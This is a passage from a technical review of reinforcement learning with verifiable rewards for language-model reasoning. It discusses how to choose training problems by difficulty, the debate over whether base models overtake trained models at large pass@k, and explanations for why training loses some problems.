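*Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared several selection methods over 1,000 updates, with eight rollouts per problem. The paper's own method, HIVE, is less likely to select a problem again after repeated unanimous groups. It then keeps the half of the remaining candidates whose text has the highest entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next token. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with the number of rollouts in brackets.

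| Model | Dynamic sampling | HIVE | PCL | Fixed filter before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4 (7.6M) | 48.8 (3.1M) | 46.2 (3.3M) | 46.9 (3.3M) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.9 (2.4M) | 60.1 (1.5M) | 53.6 (1.6M) | 50.4 (1.6M) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 34.1 (11.4M) | 34.4 (4.8M) | 31.0 (5.9M) | 24.5 (5.9M) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 54.1 (3.0M) | 54.7 (1.5M) | 50.7 (1.6M) | 50.7 (1.6M) |
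| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.8 (13.1M) | 59.7 (3.9M) | 52.0 (6.3M) | 51.6 (6.3M) |

HIVE reduced total training time by 30% to 57% compared with dynamic sampling, and accuracy was nearly the same for four of the models. Its 1.9-point lead on the 7B model comes almost entirely from MATH500, where it scored 93.0% against 82.9%. When Wu, Lu and colleagues trained the same model on a different dataset, the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other on MATH500. The results are good evidence that HIVE wastes fewer rollouts, but they only weakly support the claim that it produces a better final model.

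PCL did much worse in tests by Wu, Lu and colleagues than in those by its creators, Gao and colleagues. It trailed dynamic sampling by 2.2 to 7.3 points, even though Wu, Lu and colleagues tried both its original settings and their own and kept the better score. But they gave each method the same number of updates, which favours dynamic sampling because it could use 1.5 to 2.3 times as many rollouts. Gao and colleagues had compared methods within a fixed time. Both teams were testing their own method against a rival's, and Gholipour and colleagues note that nobody has compared the methods for predicting difficulty on a common workload.

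In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues also measured directly how much Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B learns from problems of different difficulty, using the size of each problem's gradient in the last layer, adjusted for answer length. For a given answer entropy, problems of medium difficulty gave the largest gradients, but the gradient also grew with entropy among problems of the same difficulty. This agrees with the gradient argument for medium difficulty, but it also means that two problems with the same pass rate can differ a lot in their value for training.

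A case study lists both easy and hard problems that HIVE often skipped. One of the easy ones is to find the base-5 logarithm of 625. The model had little or no success on the hard ones. One of these starts with 1,000 people in the first of 1,000 rooms. Every minute, one person in each room holding more than one moves to the next room, and the task is to find how many rooms are occupied after an hour.

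HIVE still lowers a problem's history score much more slowly after failures than after successes, so a problem the model cannot yet solve gets many more chances than one it has mastered. In typical runs, each further all-wrong group multiplies the score by 0.6 to 0.9, while each further all-correct group multiplies it by 0.05 to 0.15. With factors of 0.8 and 0.1, for example, three all-wrong groups in a row leave a score of 0.51, while three all-correct groups reduce it to the minimum of 0.01.

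### The case for the hardest problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*. They asked which tenth of a training set to use if the budget covers only a tenth. They estimated the difficulty of GSM8K's school word problems from five answers by the starting model, then did separate training runs of 1,000 updates on the easiest tenth, the hardest tenth, a random tenth, and a tenth close to the median. The table gives the gain in test accuracy in percentage points, with the share of updates that had a mixed group in brackets.

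| Model | Easiest | Near the median | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 (3.7%) | 26.7 (24.5%) | 34.2 (34.1%) | 29.5 (19.0%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 (7.8%) | 24.3 (18.9%) | 39.4 (29.5%) | 34.9 (18.4%) |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 (6.6%) | 28.5 (23.3%) | 37.3 (40.2%) | 36.2 (21.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.5 (20.9%) | 39.4 (42.0%) | 40.3 (55.2%) | 39.4 (39.3%) |

The two papers define difficulty differently. Pikus and colleagues use "medium" for problems around the median of their pool, and the models already solved many problems in that pool reliably. A problem with a pass rate near 0.5 almost always gives a mixed group, with some correct and some incorrect answers. Their medium problems gave mixed groups in less than half of the updates, and in less than a quarter for three of the models. The hardest tenth gave mixed groups most often for every model, so it was closest to what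 Bae and colleagues would select.

A filter based on the same five answers would probably have removed most of the hardest tenth. In a related experiment with 1,000 GSM8K problems, 34% to 41% had pass rates below 25%, which means at most one correct answer out of five. Problems with no correct answers were therefore probably common enough to fill the hardest tenth. Yet that tenth produced mixed groups in 30% to 55% of updates and the largest gains in the table. A problem with an initial pass rate near zero can also remain useful for training longer than one that starts at one half, which matters when the training set is small and fixed. If the pool is large and the trainer updates the filter during training, it can replace mastered problems.

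This result may not carry over well to truly difficult problems. It is surprising that models of this kind failed so often on school arithmetic, and some of their answers may have failed because of their form, since the verifier had to extract each answer and match it exactly. A model can learn the right form quickly. If the hardest tenth had really been beyond the models, training would have stalled, as Verma's first run did.

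The evidence for preferring hard problems to random ones is also uneven. For Phi-4 and Llama, the difference is about one point. Pikus and colleagues also tested a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, with a training pool of 125 problems, so each tenth contained only 12. Qwen3-4B gained 13.6 points after training on the hardest set and lost 1.6 after training on the random set, but Phi-4 gained between 29 and 33 points with each of the four sets. Their claim that only training on hard problems carries over to harder tests is based on 15 AIME problems with eight attempts each. The model trained on hard problems solved six of the 15, and the starting model solved five.

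The recommendation to save annotation money this way has a practical flaw. The trainer needs a known answer for every problem in the pool to find out which ones the model fails, and so must pay for the annotation before choosing what to annotate. The method does help when answers are already available and training time is the constraint.

The results show that a fixed set of easy problems is a poor use of training. They don't show that hard problems work better than medium ones reselected as the model improves, because Pikus and colleagues didn't test that approach.

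### Higher accuracy and wider reach

Bae and colleagues and Wu, Lu and colleagues report only pass@1 or similar averages, which can rise because a model solves new problems or because it solves old ones more reliably. Filtering also changes what the model is trained for because, as Gholipour and colleagues point out, it gives more weight to the problems that remain. A higher average doesn't show how performance changed on the problems that were removed. Answering these questions would require measuring pass@k at a large k for models trained on different difficulty bands. A comparison at k = 256 exists for updates restricted to particular success rates.

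*How LLMs Fail and Generalize in RTL Coding for Hardware Design?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer to measuring reach. The researchers used GRPO to train two versions of K2-Think, a reasoning model, to write Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. They gave each version ten attempts at each of 156 problems, both before and after training, and grouped the problems by their pass rate before training. On average, pass rates rose most on problems that had started below 0.2.

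This result is weak evidence about which problems to train on, because Liu and colleagues sorted the test problems by difficulty and did not filter the training problems. The way they measured improvement also produces part of the pattern. A pass rate of zero can only rise, and one above 0.8 has little room to. Some problems also fall into the lowest group by chance. If a model's true pass rate on a problem is 0.3, it will solve the problem at most once in ten attempts 15% of the time, and will usually do better on a second test even if it hasn't changed.

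Pass@10 rose from 78.2% to 84.0% for one version and from 82.7% to 85.3% for the other, a net gain of nine and four problems respectively. Each problem got only ten attempts, so the model may already have been able to solve these problems occasionally before training. In addition, many of the original failures were syntax errors. In the version that gained nine problems, these fell from 15.4% of attempts to 7.4%, so training may have let the model express designs it could already work out.

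Liu and colleagues count ten problems that neither version ever solved, before or after training, although their appendix lists more than ten. They take such failures as a sign that reinforcement learning cannot supply knowledge missing from pretraining. Ten attempts are too few to show that, and some of the problems look faulty. One task is to write eight flip-flops, the basic one-bit memory of a digital circuit, all triggered by the same clock edge. The natural answer is a single line of Verilog, yet the 17 models they tested, including several leading commercial ones, never passed. A broken test or a badly specified task is a more likely explanation than missing knowledge in all 17 models.

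## Does the base model overtake the trained one when both get many tries?

A model trained with RLVR usually solves more problems than its base model when each gets one try. Yue and colleagues gave such pairs of models hundreds of tries per problem and found that the base model eventually pulls ahead. The crossover is the number of tries beyond which the base model leads. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at what it could already do but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Other researchers have since disputed whether the right answers came from sound reasoning, and whether the base model overtakes the trained one at all.

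### Base and trained models with hundreds of tries

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly used models from SimpleRL-Zoo, a project that applied GRPO to Llama-3.1-8B and to Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, using training problems from GSM8K and MATH. Yue and colleagues also tested two models with higher AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model. For programming, they tested Code-R1, which was trained on 12,000 problems, and DeepCoder-14B. For visual reasoning, they trained their own Qwen2.5 vision model on geometry problems and removed multiple-choice questions from the tests.

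In their main comparisons, Yue and colleagues gave both models in a pair the same prompt, without worked examples, and sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with at most 16,384 tokens per answer. They drew 128 answers per problem on benchmarks such as MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on the much smaller AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. The lack of worked examples probably put the base models at a disadvantage, since these models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

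The trained models led with one try (k = 1) but lost their lead after tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, a trained model that started nearly 30 points ahead fell behind by the largest k tested. The programming and visual tests showed the same pattern.

Yue and colleagues also tracked a GRPO run of their own. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500. All figures in the table are percentages.

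| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Unseen problems, pass@1 | Unseen problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

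Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On the unseen problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points, or about 36 problems. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the run had gone through its 2,000 problems nearly 29 times. Some of the drop in pass@256 may come from repeating a small training set so many times, which a larger set would avoid.

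The loss in the first 150 steps was much smaller, and on MATH500 the trained model was five problems ahead at k = 256. Yue and colleagues also compared GRPO with five other algorithms on the same data. At k = 256, three of the six trained models scored slightly above the base model on the unseen problems (69.2%, 69.2% and 69.7%, against 69.1%), and all six scored slightly above it on MATH500. These differences are too small to show that training expanded the range of problems the model can solve, but they don't fit the paper's general statement that base models consistently come out ahead.

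Yue and colleagues use the same comparison to criticize current algorithms. The trained models solved between 24% and 28% of the unseen problems on the first try, while the base model solved 69% within 256 tries. They treat 69% as an upper bound on first-try accuracy and conclude that every algorithm falls more than 40 points short of it. But 69% is an upper bound only if training can't make more problems solvable, which is the point in dispute.

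One explanation for the crossover is that trained models give less varied answers, which lowers the chance that at least one of many is right. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model did slightly better but still trailed the base model at large k, so the loss of variety explains only part of the gap. Drawing 32 rollouts per problem during training instead of 8 also helped slightly. Adding a small penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128.

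The choice of what to reinforce may matter more. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B only by making wrong answers less probable. The trained models beat their base models at every number of tries up to 256. So when a verifier's marks are the only feedback, the base model does not always overtake the trained one within that range.

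### Are the trained model's solutions already in the base model?

Yue and colleagues also claimed that every line of reasoning in the trained model already exists in the base model. Their first piece of evidence is a comparison of which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 consecutive programming problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

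The counts are small. If each difference between the models were equally likely to favor either one, all four differences on AIME would favor the same model one time in eight. Two models can also solve the same problem by different methods, so the lists of solved problems are weak evidence about how the models reason.

The second piece of evidence uses perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. Suppose an answer has T tokens, and the model, given the problem and the tokens so far, assigns them the probabilities q₁ to q_T in turn. The perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities:

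$$\text{perplexity}=\left(q_1\,q_2\cdots q_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME problems at random and drew 16 answers to each from the base model and 16 from the trained one. They then measured each answer's perplexity under the base model, which is lower when the model predicts the answer better. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty, and a perplexity of 2 means it was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The trained model's answers had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so the base model predicted them at least as well as its own typical answers.

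This doesn't show that the base model would produce those answers in practice, because perplexity averages over all the tokens. Suppose a solution of 1,000 tokens is routine except for one step, which the base model would take once in a thousand times. That step raises the perplexity by only 0.7%, too little to notice on a plot, but it makes the solution a thousand times less likely. The debate is about such rare steps. Two problems are also far too few to support a claim about all of a model's reasoning.

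### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses could also explain some of the base model's successes at large k. Yue and colleagues read solutions by hand and found valid reasoning from the trained model for 23 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it had solved and for four of six on AIME. The base model's counts were 24 and five, so luck seems to have helped the two models about equally.

For AIME they also removed problems that were easy to guess. They asked the base model for an answer without any reasoning, and dropped the problems it got right occasionally but less than 5% of the time. The curves for the remaining 18 problems showed a similar trend.

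A base-model solution that Yue and colleagues print as a correct example shows how hard it is to judge reasoning. The problem gives the number of people in a town who own each of four things and asks how many own all four. After two failed attempts, the model sets up the right equation. It then totals the four ownership figures as 1,924 instead of 2,024, and subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, giving the right answer, 73. A marker who looks mainly at the method might pass this solution, but a strict one would fail it.

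Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, count a solution as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, applies the standard pass@k estimator to this stricter count. "CoT" stands for "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. There were hundreds of thousands of solutions, too many to read by hand, so they used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, as the judge. It checked each solution three times for missing steps and for errors in calculation, logic and concepts. They report results under three rules, which accept a solution if at least one check passes it, if most do, or if all do.

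On ordinary pass@k, Qwen2.5-32B caught up with and overtook the DAPO model trained from it, as Yue and colleagues had found. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every K up to 1,024. The gap was wider on AIME 2025, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model can't have memorised the solutions.

Wen and colleagues give examples of solutions the judge rejected. One is for a problem about rhombuses with their corners on a hyperbola and their diagonals crossing at the origin. The base model's solution treated every rhombus as a square, put the crossing point on the hyperbola instead of at the origin, and still reached the right answer, 480.

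The result depends heavily on the judge, whose mistakes don't affect both models equally. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 30% of sound solutions, independently each time. A base model with only one sound solution in 1,024 tries would lose credit for the problem 30% of the time, while a trained model with ten would almost never lose it. Wen and colleagues inspected such cases by hand and agreed with the judge's objections, which reduces this worry. Checking a solution three times helps less than it seems to, because the same model is likely to repeat its mistake.

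Wen and colleagues' explanation also works less well on Minerva, where Yue and colleagues found the 9-point gap. Minerva has many free-form answers, which are harder to guess than the whole numbers of AIME, yet the trained model showed no improvement on it even on CoT-Pass@K. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch with the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers. That is plausible, but if it is right, lucky guessing can't be the general explanation for the crossover. Wen and colleagues called pass@k itself a flawed measure in the 2025 version of their paper, but in the published version they claim only that it can be unreliable for base models in mathematics.

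They also have evidence from programming, where a model can hardly guess a correct solution. AceReason-Nemotron-7B was trained with RLVR from a base model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It had a higher pass@k than that base model on most of six versions of LiveCodeBench, up to k = 1,024. Skywork-OR1-7B, trained from the same base model, also had a higher pass@k than the base on the latest version. In mathematics, however, a Skywork model trained from that base had no clear advantage over it at large k, even on CoT-Pass@K.

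Wen and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let p_c be the probability that the model's reasoning on a problem is sound, α the probability that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same probability for flawed reasoning. In a large group of rollouts with reward standard deviation σ, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{sound}}=\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad A_{\text{flawed}}=-\frac{p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

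With p_c = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, these are +1.46 and −0.36. GRPO makes sound reasoning more common whenever sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. But if p_c is zero, training has no sound solution to reinforce, so the theorem is equally consistent with sharpening and with new ability. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't guarantee improvement on new problems.

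A flawed solution that ends in the right answer still earns the same reward as a sound one. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model came to answer most training problems correctly almost every time. Yet on the typical such problem, the judge accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of the correct answers. By then, every answer in the groups for these problems was correct, so GRPO could no longer fix the flawed reasoning in the others.

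Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, found a weaker link between answers and reasoning. They trained small models on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises with automatic marking, and measured two properties of the written reasoning:

- **Causal importance:** They cut the reasoning off at each point and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. If it hardly changes, the model had settled on its answer before it reasoned.
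- **Sufficiency:** They removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The reasoning is sufficient if both versions lead to the same answer.

With Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell during RLVR on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, training without reasoning worked about as well as training with it (accuracy was five points higher on average), so the model had learned these tasks without relying on written reasoning.

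This doesn't refute the AIME result, because the models were much smaller and a model may be able to do many of the tasks, such as rearranging a matrix, without writing out the steps. Neither of Yu and colleagues' measures checks whether the reasoning is correct. But their results show that higher accuracy after RLVR is not by itself evidence of better reasoning. Wen and colleagues' claim therefore depends on the judge's verdicts for the particular models they tested.

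### What it takes to establish a crossover

Both sides of this argument accept that the ordinary pass@k curves cross. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested whether the data support that claim. Let D(k) be the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's on the same problems. A crossover means D(k) is positive at some k and negative at a larger k.

Papers that report uncertainty usually put a separate error bar on each point of the curve. A 95% error bar is reliable for a single k chosen in advance. But a reader looking for a crossover searches the whole curve for a negative difference, and will find one by chance more than 5% of the time. A standard correction for many tests would be much too strict, because pass@100 and pass@101 come from the same answers and are almost equal.

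Yang's method builds one band around the whole curve:

1. For each problem, compute the difference between the two models' pass@k at every k.
2. Give each problem a random weight, use it at every k, and add up the problems' weighted deviations from the average. This imitates the error that comes from having tested one set of problems and not another.
3. Repeat this 4,000 times, and each time record the largest error anywhere on the curve, measured in standard errors.
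4. Make the band wide enough to cover that largest error in 95% of the repetitions.

The band contains the whole true curve about 95% of the time. Yang accepts a crossover if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

Yang applied this test to nine public RLVR models with token limits between 3,000 and 16,000, using 1,000 problems. Half came from MATH500 and half from the training data of one of the models, DeepScaleR. Only the 7-billion-parameter SimpleRL-Zoo model passed. Its band fell below zero from k = 114, by less than 0.1 percentage points, and the result was no longer significant after correction for testing several models.

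The nine models included all four SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used. In the raw numbers, each of the four fell behind its base model once k reached a value between 25 and 74. The three Qwen models trailed by 1.7 to 2.5 points at k = 128. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models overtook the trained ones, but these gaps are far smaller than the 9 points they reported on Minerva. Yang didn't test Minerva, so that gap could still be real.

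If a model doesn't pass this test, that is also weak evidence that it has no crossover. For ProRL-1.5B, another of the nine, Yang estimates that the test had a 21% chance of detecting a loss as large as the one in the data. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 8,000 problems. Drawing more answers per problem helps much less, because it doesn't reduce the variation between problems. With about a million answers in total, Yang calculates an 88% chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss from 4,000 problems with 128 answers per model to each problem, and a 49% chance from 1,000 problems with 512. By this calculation, a 30-problem benchmark like AIME can hardly show whether a model has a crossover, however many answers researchers draw.

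### How token limits create and hide crossovers

Base models often write longer answers than the models trained from them, so a tight token limit cuts off more of their answers and lowers their scores more. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model on the same 1,000 problems with three limits:

| Token limit | Base model's answers cut off | Trained model's answers cut off | Trained model's lead at k = 1 (points) | Crossover |
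|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 | None up to k = 64 |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 | Visible at k = 27, but fails the test |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 | Visible at k = 15, and passes the test |

A researcher who used only the lowest limit would have reported a large gain and no loss at any k. More than half of the trained model's lead at k = 1 disappeared when the limit was high enough for the base model to finish, so part of the apparent improvement in reasoning comes from finishing within the limit more often.

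Token limits can strongly affect comparisons between other pairs of models too. The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers within 8,000 tokens, and the SimpleRL-Zoo model trained from it stayed far ahead at every k up to 128. On programming problems with the same limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL were ahead of their base model at k = 1, and there was no clear evidence that they fell behind at larger k. A limit of 2,000 tokens cut off 61% to 82% of their answers and half of the base model's, and both were significantly behind at every k up to 64.

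The crossovers of the larger SimpleRL-Zoo models, though, are doubtful mainly because there were too few test problems, not because of token limits. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the three Qwen base models with 7 billion parameters or more had less than 2% of their answers cut off.

For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems and removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data or the other test sets. Four models trained with RLVR and their base models then gave 128 answers to each problem, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Yang had decided on the method of analysis beforehand.

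| Trained model | Lead at k = 1 (points) | Lead at k = 128 (points) | Crossover supported? | Range for the first loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.6 | −2.0 | Yes | k = 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 11.4 | −2.1 | Yes | k = 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5.3 | 0.8 | No | – |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 3.7 | −0.1 | No | – |

The two crossovers seem reliable. The limit still cut off 7.8% of the base model's answers and less than 1% of the trained models', so the true losses may be somewhat larger. But a loss of 2 points is only 21 or 22 of the 1,060 problems, and Yang attributes it to a small minority of problems rather than a general decline on hard ones.

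The results for the two 7-billion-parameter models agree with those of Wen and colleagues. AceReason-Nemotron, which gained at large k in programming in their tests, stayed ahead of its base model here. Skywork-OR1 ended level with its base model in mathematics, as a related model did in their tests. The four models differ in their training problems, algorithms and length of training as well as in size, so size may not be the reason the larger two showed no loss. A loss could also appear beyond 128 tries.

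### Controlled runs to 4,096 tries

Yang therefore trained five versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on problems from one pool of 8,000. Four versions used GRPO for 100 updates. Three of them differed in the number of rollouts per problem, and the fourth had a weaker drift penalty. The fifth version used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions, on the 1,405 problems in the pool that came with a solution.

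The test used 3,000 new problems. Each model first answered every problem 256 times. All the models then gave 4,096 fresh answers to each of the 700 problems that at least one model had solved eight times or fewer. Every model was practically certain to solve the other 2,300 problems with that many tries, so Yang counted the models as equal on them. The table shows how many more or fewer of the 3,000 problems each model solved than the base model at k = 4,096.

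| Training | Falls behind at | Difference at k = 4,096 | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 rollouts | k = 214 | −10 | −29 to +9 |
| GRPO, 8 rollouts | k = 178 | −17 | −37 to +3 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | k = 234 | −16 | −36 to +4 |
| GRPO, 4 rollouts, weaker drift penalty | k = 216 | −14 | −33 to +5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Never | +24 | +7 to +41 |

All four GRPO models fell behind the base model near k = 200 and were still behind at k = 4,096. These losses are much smaller than the gains at k = 1, where the solve rate of the model trained with eight rollouts was 23 percentage points higher than the base model's, equivalent to 690 problems. The losses are also uncertain. Only the eight-rollout model passed the full test for a crossover, with a first loss somewhere between k = 95 and k = 791, and its uncertainty band included zero again by k = 4,096. The runs give good evidence that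 this kind of training does not greatly expand the set of problems a model can solve. Even at the upper end of the bands, the GRPO models would solve at most nine more problems than the base model.

The supervised model gained less at k = 1, about 12 points, but stayed ahead of the base model at every k. It isn't directly comparable with GRPO because it was trained on worked solutions, which could contain steps the base model rarely or never takes. Still, the result shows that a model can improve its average accuracy without solving fewer problems when given many tries. The GRPO runs were also short, with 17 to 30 times fewer steps than DeepScaleR or ProRL, so they can't show what longer training would do.

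Yang had tried to predict these results from the first 256 answers per problem. The predictions placed the GRPO crossovers roughly correctly but got two comparisons backwards at k = 4,096. They put the supervised model slightly behind its base model and the GRPO model with four rollouts ahead of its base model. A problem with a pass rate of 0.001 and one with a pass rate of 0.00001 will both usually show no success in 256 tries, but with 4,096 tries the chance of at least one success is 98% for the first and 4% for the second.

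## Why does training lose some problems, and does their difficulty matter?

A crossover is the net result of problems gained and lost in training. Yang found a statistically reliable crossover for DeepScaleR-1.5B, which solved 21 fewer of the 1,060 competition problems than its base model when each model had 128 tries per problem. It failed every try on 33 problems that the base model solved at least once, and it solved 12 that the base model never did.

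Researchers have proposed four explanations for why training loses some problems. The model may produce too few correct answers to a hard problem for training to reinforce them. Learning to solve one problem may undo the model's ability to solve another. Training may also continue on problems that can no longer expand what the model can solve, or the model may come to favor a tempting wrong answer. Several of these could be true at once. The explanations differ on whether a problem's difficulty determines what happens to it, and therefore on what trainers should do with the problems that a difficulty band removes.

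### Too few correct answers to reinforce

Zhou divides problems into four regimes by the base model's pass rate:

- **Solved-easy:** the pass rate is above 0.6.
- **Reachable:** it is between 0.1 and 0.6.
- **Boundary:** it is below 0.1, but pass@256 is above 0.4, which requires a pass rate of at least about 0.002.
- **Out of reach:** pass@256 is 0.4 or less.

Zhou expects the losses to occur in the boundary regime and explains them with a two-mode model. The base model's answers to a problem are either correct, with total probability w, or belong to a wrong mode, with probability 1 − w. If training reached the exact optimum, it would make the correct answers more probable however small w was. In practice, training uses small groups of rollouts, and at w = 0.01, 92% of groups of eight are all wrong and contribute nothing to the GRPO update. Meanwhile, updates on other problems also sharpen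 the model's answers to this one, because all problems share the same parameters. The model may settle on the wrong mode before it has sampled a correct answer often enough to reinforce it.

In the idealised version, the trained model always solves problems with w above a threshold and never solves those with w below it, so a problem below the threshold loses its whole pass@k. At k = 256, that loss is 0.92 for a problem with w = 0.01 but only 0.025 for one with w = 0.0001, because its pass@k was already close to zero before training.

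Zhou's remedy is a change to GRPO called per-problem base anchoring. The base model first attempts each training problem eight times. If it succeeds at least once, GRPO trains on the problem. If it never succeeds, as happened for about 70% of problems, anchoring replaces the GRPO update with a penalty for drifting from the base model on that problem. Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on olympiad problems from Omni-MATH, three times with anchoring and three times without. On unseen problems, average pass@1 was 29.0% with anchoring and 25.1% without, and pass@256 was 73.0% with anchoring and 68.3% without. The base model scored 10.2% on pass@1 and 69.1% on pass@256.

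The table compares anchoring with simpler treatments, using one run of each. The last column gives the percentage-point change in pass@256 on boundary problems.

| Treatment | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) | Change on boundary problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 25.0 | 68.4 | −39 |
| Anchor the risky problems | 28.8 | 73.2 | +2 |
| Drop the risky problems | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
| Protect a random 70% of problems | 22.4 | 69.7 | −24 |
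| Penalise drift on every problem | 23.8 | 70.3 | −18 |
| Stop at step 300 of 1,000 | 25.0 | 70.2 | −16 |

Dropping the risky problems is in effect a difficulty filter based on the base model's attempts, which Zhou resampled every 100 steps. It beat plain GRPO on both measures. Missing evidence alone doesn't predict this, because all-wrong groups have no effect on GRPO anyway. Dropping these problems removes only their occasional mixed groups, the ones that in Zhou's model could keep training from losing them. Anchoring did even better, so the problems seem useful for holding the model in place even when it can't learn to solve them.

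Zhou also measured the losses on problems held out of training. The model never trained on rollouts for these problems, so a shortage of correct rollouts could have affected them only indirectly, through similar problems in the training set.

If training loses problems mainly because none of the rollouts in a group are correct, larger groups should help. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.05, every rollout fails in 81% of groups of four and 44% of groups of 16. Yet in Yang's controlled runs, the models trained with four, eight and 16 rollouts lost similar numbers of problems. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the runs were short and even 16 rollouts rarely include a success on the hardest problems.

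Some of Zhou's figures need checking. Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems in the boundary regime but only 201 in all four regimes together, which can't be right if both counts use the same definition. Zhou also reports that the first GRPO run scored 25.1% at k = 1 and 68.3% at k = 256 on Omni-MATH, and 74.4% and 97.2% on MATH500. Yue and colleagues published the same four scores for their own run after 150 steps, although Zhou trained for 1,000. Separate runs would hardly ever agree so closely.

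### Damage from learning other problems

Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, studied how an update on one problem affects the others. Suppose the model takes a small step of size η on answer y to problem x, which has advantage A. The log-probability of answer y′ to another problem x′ then changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(y'\mid x')\approx \eta\,A\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y'\mid x')$$

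Each gradient points in the direction that makes its answer more probable. Reinforcing y makes y′ more probable if the two gradients point partly the same way, and less probable if they point partly in opposite directions. When y′ is correct, Nguyen and colleagues call this drop in probability negative interference.

To measure this, they had the base model write four answers to each training problem and tracked the probability of the correct ones during training. Each update changed these probabilities more than earlier updates had, and increasingly lowered them. Across pairs of checkpoints from the same run, larger drops in the probability of correct answers to the test problems went with larger drops in pass@128.

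The measure is flawed because it tracks the probability of particular solutions, not the chance of solving the problem. Suppose a model solves a problem by two methods equally often, and training moves it almost entirely to one of them. The log-probability of solutions by the other method drops steeply, even if the model now solves the problem more often. The correlation with pass@128 suggests that the measure also captures real losses, but it doesn't establish the cause.

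In this account, difficulty matters. On MATH500, the problems on which the trained model got worse were mostly those where the base model had given correct solutions a low probability. Nguyen and colleagues call this pattern winner-take-all. The model samples its likely solutions most often, so they receive most of the reinforcement, while interference makes the rest less likely.

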